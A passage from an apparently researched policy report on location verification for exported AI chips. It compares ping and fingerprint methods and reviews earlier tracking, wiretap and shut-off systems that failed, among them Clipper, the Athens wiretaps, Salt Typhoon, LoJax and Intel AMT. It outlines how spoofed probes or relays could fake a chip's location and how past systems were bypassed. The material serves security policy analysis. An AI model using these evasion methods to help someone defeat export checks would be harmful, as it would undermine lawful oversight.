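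That was the largest of several batches in 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that in May Nvidia fixed 14 driver flaws, the worst rated 8.8, in products that included its Tesla line for data centers. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Son, 2026) covers the August patches for Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer and for the software that manages networks between servers. On December 7, Nvidia disclosed another driver flaw rated 8.8, this time on Linux. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) explains that a user without administrator rights could exploit it to alter memory that should be read-only. Each time, Nvidia released a software update, which protects only the owners who install it.

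A flaw with a high score can still require the attacker to have access to the machine already. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), the record for one of the May flaws, says that the attacker must have a low-privilege account on the machine. The December flaw also requires local access. A customer of a shared cloud server may already have enough access, but someone attacking a ministry's private cluster would first have to get in. A badly written ping agent could let them in, and they could then use a driver flaw to take over the rest of the server.

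Criminals already exploit such flaws. NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, said on December 6 that attackers had used flaws in Nvidia's GPU drivers to break into its systems in Gwangju and install malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that they reached a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. NHN hasn't said which flaws the attackers used, or confirmed that they stole data. The case didn't involve a location-tracking mandate, but it is the best evidence so far that a flaw in GPU software can let outsiders into a lawful operator's systems.

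Attackers can also get in through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that large servers usually have so that technicians can turn the power on and off or replace firmware remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects "can be catastrophic" if the wrong person gains access to it. They say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the controller from customers' data and let it see only anonymous information about the card's health, but an intruder could still cut the server's power. Such servers therefore already have a kind of remote shut-off, although it belongs to their owners and works on one data center's machines at a time.

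The long list of flaws supports critics who distrust any new code in Nvidia's firmware. But it doesn't show how risky a ping feature would be, because firmware that only signs a number would have far fewer places for mistakes than a graphics driver.

### Cost at scale and code that nobody has tested

Laboratory papers usually report how long it takes to break one machine, and a smuggler would want to know the cost for thousands. Suppose a location check relied on the server processor's attestation and on a registry of approved processors. To hide 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, a smuggler would need keys from 1,250 servers. At TEE.fail's 15 minutes each, that comes to

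1,250 × 15 minutes ≈ 313 hours

or about eight working weeks for one person with one interposer. Opening and reassembling the servers could add a lot to that. If the check accepted any genuine Intel processor and had no registry, a single stolen key might be enough for all of them.

The same calculation cannot be done for a check that relies on the GPU's own key, because no one has published the time, cost or failure rate of extracting one. A laboratory fee of $5,000 a chip would probably not deter a smuggler whose GPUs cost $30,000 each, but losing half the chips during extraction might. The discovery of a software flaw that exposed the keys, as happened with AMD's Milan processors, would also change the result immediately.

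The tracking firmware itself is harder to test. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, say that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. They recommend pilot programs and organized attempts to break each design. These would be most useful before a mandate, while engineers could still change the firmware without updating chips all over the world.

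## Tests and simulations of location checks

Engineers have tested parts of a location check on real GPUs, and analysts have modeled what a full system would cost. Most of this work measured whether the checks correctly identify or locate a chip when no one is cheating, and much less of it involved attempts to cheat or break in.

### The H100 prototype

At least one team has run the ping method on H100s, in what Avellar and Grunewald call a "rudimentary version". The CAIS Action Fund cites "working prototypes" as evidence that the technology is feasible. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers. None of these accounts names the team or gives the number of chips, the distances or the error. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can answer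 a location challenge, but not that it can do so accurately or under attack.

The CAIS Action Fund also says that pings can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). This is a claim about the method in general, not the prototype's measured error. Under the strict speed-of-light limit, that accuracy would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the round trip, the server's processing and the GPU's signing of the message. Each millisecond spent signing adds 100 kilometers to the radius of the area where the chip could be.

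A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a smuggler who sped up signing could then keep the GPU farther away than the check indicated. To use invented figures, if GPUs usually took 20 milliseconds to sign and an owner found a way to do it in 15, the GPU could be 500 kilometers farther away. Tests therefore need to report how long signing takes and how much that time varies.

Schemes that estimate a position from typical internet delays can be more precise than the strict limit. The anonymous implementation plan cites experiments that achieved a median error under 100 kilometers with 80 landmarks in Europe, and similar precision with 450 in the United States. These results are encouraging for internet timing, but the experiments didn't measure the delay a GPU adds by signing its replies. Half of the errors were also larger than the median, which gives little indication of how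 large the worst ones were.

The plan would convert delays into distances by having landmarks ping each other and drawing a curve above about 95 percent of the results. The curve gives the greatest distance a signal is likely to have covered in a given time. In the other 5 percent of cases, honest machines are farther apart than this limit. A smuggler with a fast private line could try to exceed it too, which would be impossible if the limit were based on the speed of light.

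Transformer suggests that landmarks could run on existing infrastructure, given the use of Google's servers. It reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, which accounts for the $2.5 million to $12.5 million that Avellar and Grunewald give for the network. Renting servers could save time and money, but the regulator would depend on the cloud company to keep each landmark physically secure and to be truthful about where it is. The anonymous plan also advises against data centers that route traffic over a private backbone, which can add delay. Large cloud companies, including Google, rely heavily on such backbones.

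The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The software used communication delays and the GPU's confidential-computing features. Because the demonstration was private, outsiders have no error rate to examine and cannot test whether a false location would fool the software.

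### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel tried to identify GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences. They rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran their program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the record a factory would make and two as later checks. They then matched each check to the record that differed least from it.

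The better match from a pair of runs was always right, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 98.5 percent, so the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, each weekly check of a million chips would produce 15,000 false alarms. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints per chip to keep accuracy high.

A regulator would also face a harder task than the test did. Tee and Happel's method picked the closest record, so it always named one of the 24 GPUs. A regulator would have to decide whether an answer was close enough to one particular chip's record, and reject a substitute GPU that had never been registered. Runs on the same GPU were generally much more alike than runs on different ones, but a few varied a lot. Tightening the cutoff to catch more substitutes would therefore also reject more genuine chips.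 Tee and Happel don't report the rate of either error.

Each challenge must use a new seed, or a smuggler could replay a saved answer. The seeds must also be unpredictable, or the smuggler could run the likely ones before moving the chip. In a further test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, Tee and Happel found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would have to record its answers to all the seeds that landmarks might later send. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the test, the recording would take

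260 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 6,000 seconds

or about an hour and 40 minutes per chip. The manufacturer would then have to keep those answers secret. A registry of public keys is useless to a forger, but a thief who stole the fingerprint records could answer for every chip in them without having any of the chips. Tee and Happel's method therefore protects against someone cutting open a GPU to extract its key, but it makes a database theft much more serious.

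The program's slowness is another obstacle. It takes 2.9 seconds to run, so even a one percent variation could hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who made it 7 percent faster would save about 200 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fiber to the other side of the Earth and back. The fingerprint would still show which GPU had answered, but the timing would give almost no information about its location. Tee and Happel name overclocking, or running a chip above its normal speed, as one way an adversary might gain time. They don't report how much the running time varied in their trial.

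Tee and Happel also say they haven't established whether fingerprints stay the same at different temperatures, after shipping or a restart, or as a GPU ages. They developed the program by trial and error because GPU designs are proprietary, and they say it would probably take several rounds of attack and redesign to show that nobody can imitate a chip.

One clear advantage of the method for a lawful owner is that it runs as ordinary GPU software, so it needs no new firmware and doesn't use the device key. But Tee and Happel also suggest developing many fingerprint programs and holding some back, so that a smuggler who had defeated all the known ones might face an unfamiliar program in the next challenge.

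Letting landmarks send new code to every GPU they check would make the system harder to cheat but more dangerous to install. Owners couldn't inspect the code in advance, because the check depends on the code being unexpected. An intruder who took over a landmark could try to send a malicious program. The Rowhammer attacks on workstation GPUs needed only permission to run an ordinary program, so an interface that runs new code would be much riskier than one that signs a number. The manufacturer could sign each new program to prevent forgeries, but that would create another signing key to protect.

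### Testing claimed locations with public probes

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines a different fingerprint with network timing. The method is for customers who rent a GPU and want to check that the provider has supplied the right model at the promised site. It needs neither administrator rights nor a manufacturer's key. A program measures how long each part of the GPU takes to read different regions of memory. The customer then puts a summary of those times and the network measurements into a small file, the topology certificate. Hashes, short codes calculated from the data, reveal any later change to the file.

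The memory timings barely changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. They also distinguished GPU generations by their internal layout. The H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66. The newer B200's fell into two groups of 74, which match the two pieces of silicon in its package. Alpay and Alpay report 100 percent accuracy in identifying individual GPUs, but they got this result by comparing two different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They rely on earlier research for evidence that timing can tell apart two GPUs of the same model.

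Alpay and Alpay tested location claims using the speed-of-light limit for fiber. Each landmark's timing sets a maximum distance to the machine, and a claimed site fails if it lies outside any of the resulting circles. They first had a rented machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, time replies from distant landmarks. Later they reversed the direction and used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published positions, to time connections to two rented GPUs. They also tested decoys, false locations that a dishonest provider might claim.

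| Test | Timings used | Tightest distance limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia times replies from landmarks | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine decoys but accepted Reykjavik |
| Probes time a B200 | 168 | 79 km | Placed it within 44 km of the claimed site and ruled out all 11 decoys |
| Probes time an older V100 | 167 | 298 km | Placed it within 270 km of the claimed site and ruled out all 11 decoys |

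Reykjavik is about 3,700 kilometers from Sofia, so the first test could barely place a machine on the right continent. The B200 result was much more precise because one probe was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. These distances are good evidence that ordinary internet connections can support a useful check when a landmark is nearby. The V100 result shows that a sparser network gives weaker limits on a machine's location.

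A 169th probe reported a round trip to the B200 of less than a millisecond, too short for any signal to have covered the distance from the probe's registered location. Alpay and Alpay attribute the reading to an error in that registered location, not an attack. Their program looked for the largest set of readings that could all be true together and discarded this one.

The same filter would be much less reliable against deliberate deception. Suppose a smuggler put a probe beside a GPU in Shenzhen, registered the probe in Singapore, and delayed the GPU's replies to all the other probes. The falsely registered probe would report a very fast reply, which would suggest that the GPU was in Singapore. The slow replies to correctly registered probes wouldn't contradict this, because a nearby machine can also reply slowly. All the readings could then be consistent with Singapore, in which case the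 filter wouldn't discard the false one. A regulator would need probes whose locations it had checked itself.

Alpay and Alpay recognize that a dishonest operator might relay messages through another machine. They argue that the fingerprint solves this problem because a substitute GPU would have different memory timings. But the other machine wouldn't have to reproduce those timings, because in their location tests the server answered the timed connections, while the GPU's fingerprint came from a separate measurement. A cheap computer in Singapore could answer the connections and get the fingerprint from the registered GPU in Shenzhen. The hashes would show that nobody had edited the certificate since its creation, but not that both measurements came from the same place.

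A smuggler could also save the memory timings and submit them again, because the method, unlike Tee and Happel's, has no changing seeds. This matters less when a customer runs the measuring program, as Alpay and Alpay intend, than under export controls, where the suspected smuggler would run it. Alpay and Alpay say their guarantee "is not tamper-proof" and describe the certificate as a check for cooperative hosts.

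The tests with RIPE Atlas also required an open port, because the rented machines didn't answer ordinary pings. Owners who allow only outgoing connections would block such probes, but the owner's server could avoid the problem by starting the check itself. The measurements are public, so other researchers can recompute the locations. For a bank or a ministry, this would be a drawback, because it would help strangers link a machine's network address to its location.

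### CSET's criteria and cost model

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a comparison of location methods. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, its four criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network topology or pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

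In CSET's security test, "secure" seems to mean hard for a chip's owner to deceive. Mailing in a chip for inspection failed the test, even though it opens no network connection and adds no software, and so gives a remote attacker almost nothing to exploit. A passing result is therefore reassuring to a regulator worried about smugglers, but it doesn't show that ping software would be safe for a lawful owner to run.

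The experts also disagree about how easily owners could fool some inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests, a form of mail-in inspection, as highly effective, but acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or move the requested serial number to another chip. They would train embassy staff to look for both tricks. They also worry that AI could generate fake live video of a data center that appears to follow the rules. For video inspections, they recommend unpredictable instructions from the auditor and cameras with their own cryptographic keys.

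Physical inspections can also fail, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrates. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to examine its labels for tampering. A stronger test would be to power on the chip and have it prove its identity with its device key. The inspection would then depend on some of the same technology as a ping, but the inspector could also see the machine.

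CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios to estimate what pings and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result is strong for the assumptions CSET tried, but every scenario uses the same basic model with different inputs, so the number of scenarios can't make up for anything missing from the model.

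The result is plausible because a landmark network can serve many chips at little extra cost. Even at $12.5 million a year, a network covering a million chips would cost only $12.50 per chip. Inspectors have to travel to each site, although they don't have to check every chip when they get there. If 4,000 of a site's 10,000 chips were missing, and an inspector asked to see ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten would be present is

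0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. The inspector would almost certainly notice the diversion unless the owner could stage convincing substitutes. Most of the cost is in getting a competent inspector to the site and preventing that kind of fraud.

A serious security flaw could change the comparison. Suppose one forced the owners of a million GPUs to take them offline for a day, and each GPU would otherwise have earned $2 an hour. The lost income would be

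1,000,000 × 24 × $2 = $48 million

or almost four times the yearly cost of the $12.5 million network. The outage and the rental price are invented, and a flaw might be much less disruptive. Still, a cost model that counted only landmarks, software and staff would miss this risk, which inspections don't create.

CSET found that pings have "serious limitations" and would use inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. Feldgoise says that location checks could deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but that the size of this effect is "unknowable." The figure for chips detected per dollar therefore doesn't measure how much smuggling a mandate would prevent.

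### Attacks on a complete system

None of these projects tested a complete tracking system across a large fleet while attackers tried to defeat it. Tee and Happel tested identification without measuring location, and Alpay and Alpay didn't include a hostile operator. CSET's scenarios are useful for comparing budgets, but a simulation can't reveal an unknown bug in a manufacturer's firmware.

Lucid Computing, which develops AI verification technology, has proposed a more demanding test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a demonstrator with 16 H100s, in which verification equipment would run alongside live work. Planned results include vulnerability reports and patched firmware and software. The company says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 AI processors is "unsolved."

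A small testbed is useful for finding bugs, but it can easily miss rare failures. If one check in 1,000 failed by mistake, a year of weekly checks on 16 chips would have about a 44 percent chance of producing no failures. A small testbed also couldn't show what happens when one faulty update reaches thousands of data centers, or when a landmark outage leaves many owners without a valid check at the same time.

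Trade associations have asked for location technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since opponents resist deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. A trial with several thousand chips would give both sides better evidence without requiring the software everywhere first. Nvidia could also publish failure rates from Fleet Intelligence. To test security as well as reliability, Nvidia would have to let outside researchers try to forge locations, take over landmarks and break into a customer's server through the agent.

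## Security failures in earlier tracking, access and shut-off systems

Attackers have not yet faced a mandatory chip-tracking system at full scale, but they have had decades to work on older systems with similar parts. Governments have made telephone companies build wiretaps into their networks, and manufacturers have sold laptops, cars and phones that others can locate or disable. Some of these systems failed badly, while others have worked for years. A failure is good evidence about AI chip tracking only if a chip-tracking system would share the part that failed.

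### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government offered industry the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and data but gave police a way to decrypt them. The government controlled exports of encryption under the same laws as rocket launchers, but it promised to let companies sell Clipper products abroad freely. The Chip Security Act also uses export rules to get a security feature adopted.

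Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the Clipper chip's best-known flaw. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how the system worked. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of an encrypted call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum to detect errors or tampering. Police with a warrant could intercept the block, look up the serial number, get both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call.

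The designers wanted to stop people from using the encryption without sending the block, so a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could check only the block's checksum, not whether the encrypted call key was real. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) tries. Blaze connected a card containing a related chip to a computer and found that a search of about that length produced a block the chip accepted. A user could send that block and talk securely to someone with an unmodified device, and police would be unable to decrypt the call.

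The flaw Blaze found therefore let users escape the escrow. It didn't let outsiders eavesdrop, since they would still have needed the chip's key or a way to break the cipher. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy mistakenly says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor." NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says flaws in Clipper could have let malicious parties "tamper with the software." Blaze did find a way to forge a block of data, but he altered no software. The forgery protected the user's call at the government's expense, just as a smuggler who faked a chip's location would be deceiving the government.

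NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, played down the finding in a reply to Blaze's draft. It maintained that the system still met its basic objective of combining secure communications with lawful wiretaps, and stressed that private use was voluntary. But voluntary use made evasion even easier, because anyone worried about police could buy a different product.

A well-designed ping wouldn't have the same weakness. The landmark holds each chip's public key and can check exactly which chip signed the reply, which Clipper's receiver couldn't do. Modern signatures are also far too long to guess. Trying every value of even a 64-bit checksum would have taken more than half a million years at a million tries a second. But Clipper's designers, like the designers of a location check, had to protect a feature from the person holding the device.

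Blaze thinks the Clipper chip's key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum, because the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target and the expensive hardware was competing with software encryption that cost almost nothing to copy. AT&T made the only full Clipper product, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000, so the chip's history offers little evidence of how a mandated backdoor fares in wide use. A database for chip tracking would carry a similar risk, though a stolen list of locations wouldn't decrypt anything. The keys for a shut-off system would be closer to Clipper's escrowed keys, since a thief could use them directly.

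### Wiretaps turned against Vodafone's customers

Outsiders used the interception system in Vodafone's Greek network to spy on lawful users. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software in three of the company's telephone exchanges. The software secretly copied the calls of about 100 people to other mobile phones, along with the callers' locations. The targets included the prime minister, his defense and foreign ministers, senior military officers and an employee of the US embassy.

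In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the attack on Vodafone from parliamentary testimony and technical records. Ericsson made Vodafone's exchanges and divided lawful interception between two programs. One managed and logged police requests, and the other copied the calls. Vodafone hadn't bought the interception option, so it didn't have the management program. But an ordinary software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the program that copied calls, and the intruders learned to operate it directly.

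The intruders did this by altering 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the exchange. Ericsson had designed its exchanges so that technicians could change the code without a restart that would cut off calls, and this helped the intruders too. An auditor could normally find wiretaps that had no warrant by comparing the active ones with the recorded requests, but Vodafone had the wiretap function without that safeguard. The intruders also kept their list of numbers in a hidden part of the exchange's memory.

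The software also hid itself from Vodafone's staff. It removed its own entries from the list of running programs, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it falsified the checksums technicians used to look for altered code. An administrator who typed six spaces after certain harmless commands could turn off the activity log and use the wiretaps. On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the error reports and found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorized code.

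Vodafone then made the intruders harder to catch. Its chief executive ordered the software's removal on March 8, which probably warned them before police could trace the phones receiving the calls. The exchanges had kept some activity logs for only five days. The company later erased access records during an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for one site under its normal retention policy. Greece's communications privacy authority fined it €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, investigators still hadn't identified the intruders or determined whether an insider had helped.

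The case is strong evidence that a dormant function can endanger even a company that never chose to use it. It is most relevant to proposals to put a throttle or shut-off in every chip and activate it later. A location ping is less useful to a spy than a phone call because it returns only a signed number. An attacker would also need a stolen signing key or a firmware flaw to alter a GPU's code. Still, an owner who relied on the chip to report its own firmware could miss tampering, as Vodafone did. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest monitoring from a separate computer, so that rogue software can't alter the records that would reveal it. The same precaution would suit a company that runs landmarks or stores location records.

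### What Salt Typhoon found in the telephone networks

Since 1994, US law has required communications companies to design their systems so that police can carry out wiretaps. In October 2024, news outlets reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers may have spent months inside the systems used for court-approved wiretaps.

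Critics of mandated access saw this as the disaster they had predicted. EPIC, a privacy group, says the hack succeeded by exploiting the wiretap system that telephone companies had to build. Official accounts are more cautious. In November 2024, the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (FBI and CISA, 2024) confirmed in a joint statement that Chinese hackers had compromised several telecommunications networks. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. This seriously harmed the wiretap system's confidentiality, but the statement doesn't say that the hackers used the system to get in.

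The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) says only that the hackers "may have" targeted the wiretap systems, and notes that the government had not disclosed their methods. According to Fortune (2024), officials told reporters in December 2024 that they thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, not just wiretap data.

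Later accounts suggest that the hackers got in by more ordinary means. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with other agencies on activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, describes attacks on the large routers at the core and edges of telephone companies' networks. The law firm Alston & Bird says in its summary of the advisory that the hackers typically got in through publicly known flaws in such equipment. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hackers also used SS7, an old signaling system, for some early reconnaissance. Two former officials said the hackers didn't use it to enter the networks.

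The evidence best supports the view that the wiretap systems were a valuable target inside networks that were already easy to enter. The wiretap mandate made the break-in more damaging, but nobody has publicly shown that it made the break-in possible. A database of chip locations could be stolen in the same way. Even if a company secured its ping software perfectly, an attacker could still reach the database through an outdated router.

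Gallagher counts at least nine major American providers among the victims, while SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies. T-Mobile largely escaped because it detected the intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable to a compromised machine. The owner of a tracked chip could also disconnect it if the chip only reported its location, but a chip that needed online licenses would stop working once its license ran out.

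The government had known the networks were weak. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities," but CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That is hard to prove, since companies might have been slow to comply, but the episode is a reason to decide in advance who must publish flaws in a chip-tracking system, and when.

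Federal agencies can lose such data too. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that intruders entered the networks the FBI uses to manage wiretaps. The affected system held surveillance data and personal details about people under investigation. Suspected Chinese hackers got in through a third party, according to CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident*. If the FBI couldn't keep them out, it would be unwise to assume that BIS could protect a record of every exported AI chip.

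### The laptop tracker that spies copied

Absolute Software's LoJack is the closest of these products to chip tracking. It reports a stolen laptop's location, and part of it sits in the laptop's firmware to survive a thief's attempts to erase it. Many manufacturers installed the firmware part before sale and left it inactive until the owner signed up.

ESET's *LoJax* (2018), by a Slovak security company, describes how the older version worked:

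1. When the laptop started, the firmware temporarily replaced a Windows program that checks the disk for errors.
2. The replacement installed a small agent, set it to run at every start, and put the original program back.
3. If the full tracking program was missing, the small agent contacted Absolute's server, downloaded it and ran it.

The small agent could not verify that it was connected to Absolute's server. The agent's file contained the server's address, disguised by a simple operation that used the same one-byte key in every copy ESET studied. Anyone who could change the file could redirect the agent to a different server, which could then make it download and run any program.

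Researchers described parts of this design in 2009 and published the details of the network protocol in 2014. ESET knew of no significant misuse until hackers began altering the agent, which they had begun doing by early 2017. The hackers belonged to Sednit, also called Fancy Bear, which the US Justice Department has blamed for the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee. They changed only a few dozen bytes, mostly to replace the server's address. Researchers named the altered version LoJax. Many antivirus programs already treated the original agent as legitimate, so they were less likely to flag LoJax.

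In at least one case, Sednit also imitated the firmware part. Its tools copied the firmware from a computer's memory chip, added a malicious module and wrote the result back. The module reinstalled LoJax whenever the computer started, so LoJax could survive reinstalling Windows or replacing the hard drive. This worked only on machines whose firmware protections were faulty or misconfigured.

ESET found that the hacking group behind LoJax, Sednit, distributed altered copies of one old LoJack agent. ESET did not find that the group had taken over the LoJack service, though accounts of LoJax can give that impression. Most of the affected machines that ESET examined also showed traces of Sednit's other tools, which may well have provided the original access. ESET found few samples, and the targets were mainly government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. Absolute said in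 2018 that recent versions of its software didn't have the weaknesses.

LoJax is good evidence that a tracker can help an intruder stay hidden on a machine, but weaker evidence that a tracker lets an intruder in. A ping agent that checked the landmark's certificate and couldn't download programs would avoid the worst of the problem.

### Remote control in computers and vehicles

Intel's Management Engine is a small separate computer inside most modern Intel systems that runs its own firmware beneath the operating system. Like the proposed chip controls, it can't easily be removed by owners. On many business computers it includes Active Management Technology, which lets a company's technicians control a machine over the network and turn it on or off.

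In May 2017, Intel disclosed that an attacker could log in to this feature without a password. The program compared only as many characters of the encoded password as the visitor had sent, so it accepted an empty response. The attack required the feature to be switched on and the machine to be reachable over the network. An attacker who logged in could restart or shut down the computer, as its own technicians could.

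A second set of flaws became public that November. Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies showed that they could run their own unsigned code on the Management Engine. The attack required writing to the computer's firmware memory, so the danger came mostly from people with physical access or intruders who already had deep control of the machine. Intel released a fix, but anyone who could write to that memory could also restore the flawed version.

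Positive Technologies had also discovered an undocumented setting that turned off most of the Management Engine soon after the computer started. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for a US government security program, but ordinary buyers had no official way to use it. If American agencies wanted chips without location firmware for their sensitive systems, foreign governments would have reason to ask for the same.

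Vehicle trackers are a simpler example of how location reporting and shut-off can fail together. In July 2022, the security company BitSight reported serious flaws in the MV720, a cheap tracker from the Chinese company MiCODUS that can also cut a vehicle's fuel. The server software contained a master password that would let anyone who found it send commands to a tracker as its owner. Many owners had never changed the default password, 123456. MiCODUS claimed 1.5 million trackers in use, and BitSight found users in 169 countries, including government and military bodies. An attacker could have followed vehicles or disabled them, though CISA knew of no attacks when it issued a warning. BitSight published the flaws after trying for months to get MiCODUS to fix them.

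The MV720 is close to the worst case that critics of chip tracking describe, because one weak password protects both its location feature and its shut-off. It is a poor comparison for a ping, which needs no shut-off command. It is also weak evidence of how carefully Nvidia would write such a feature, but it shows that flawed products can spread around the world before anyone examines them.

Researchers have also found security flaws in the systems of large, well-funded carmakers. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep over its cellular connection and cut its power on a highway while a journalist was driving. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers found that they could locate, unlock or start many Kia cars using only the license plate number. The flaw was in a website for dealers, which let the researchers register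 as dealers. Kia fixed it before they described it publicly. A chip-tracking company could make the same mistake in a customer portal even if its chips' firmware had no flaws.

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested how much control manufacturers had over two of its electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter drove the buses into a disused mine to isolate them from outside signals and examined what each could send and receive. Yutong could update its bus remotely and had access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, use that access to stop the bus. The VDL bus had no remote updates.

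Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and Ruter could disconnect the bus from the internet without taking it out of service. Still, the test showed that Yutong didn't need a dedicated kill switch to be able to shut off the bus, because a channel for updating the power system was enough. Data-center GPUs wouldn't need one either, because they already accept signed updates from Nvidia.

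### Nvidia's stolen certificates

In February 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into the network of Nvidia, which would supply many of the tracked chips. The group stole a large amount of internal data and published some of it, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Nvidia had used these to show that Windows programs and drivers were its own.

Both Nvidia certificates had expired, but a Windows rule meant to keep old hardware working still allowed some drivers signed with them. Within days, researchers found malware that other criminals had signed with the certificates. Any Windows computer might trust the signature, so the malware could also affect people who weren't Nvidia customers.

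Nothing in the published files is known to have let anyone sign firmware for Nvidia's GPUs. That would have been much worse, and companies normally guard firmware keys more closely than those for ordinary software. The theft is still direct evidence that outsiders can get signing keys from Nvidia, and it illustrates how hard such keys are to retire. Windows users could be at risk from keys that had expired years before, and chips in offline data centers might keep accepting firmware signed with a stolen key for even longer.

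### Locks that mostly worked

Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone in 2013, and it has since run on a very large number of phones. When an owner turns on the feature for finding a lost phone, Apple's servers link the phone to their account. A thief can erase the phone, but it must then contact Apple's server, which blocks setup without the owner's password or consent.

Apple's Activation Lock seems to have made stealing iPhones less rewarding. Officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 25 percent in New York and 40 percent in San Francisco in the year after Apple introduced it, though other changes in crime may have contributed. Thieves also found ways around the lock, such as tricking owners into giving up their passwords or selling phones for parts. In 2019 a researcher published an exploit for the boot code in several generations of iPhone, which helped people partly bypass the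 lock on those models. Because that code was permanent, Apple couldn't fix phones it had already sold, but it used different code in newer ones.

Attackers have occasionally used remote locking against device owners. In 2014, someone locked the phones of some Apple customers, many in Australia, and demanded money to unlock them. Apple said nobody had breached its service, and the attacker had probably used passwords stolen from other websites. Owners who had already set a passcode could use it to unlock their phones.

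The design has held up for several reasons. It checks a phone during setup, so an outage at Apple doesn't stop phones already in use. The phone's owner also wants the lock to work and has little reason to attack it, whereas the owner of a chip subject to an exporter's location check may be the suspect. Nvidia argues, fairly, that phone-finding features are a poor model for a GPU kill switch because the user chooses and controls them.

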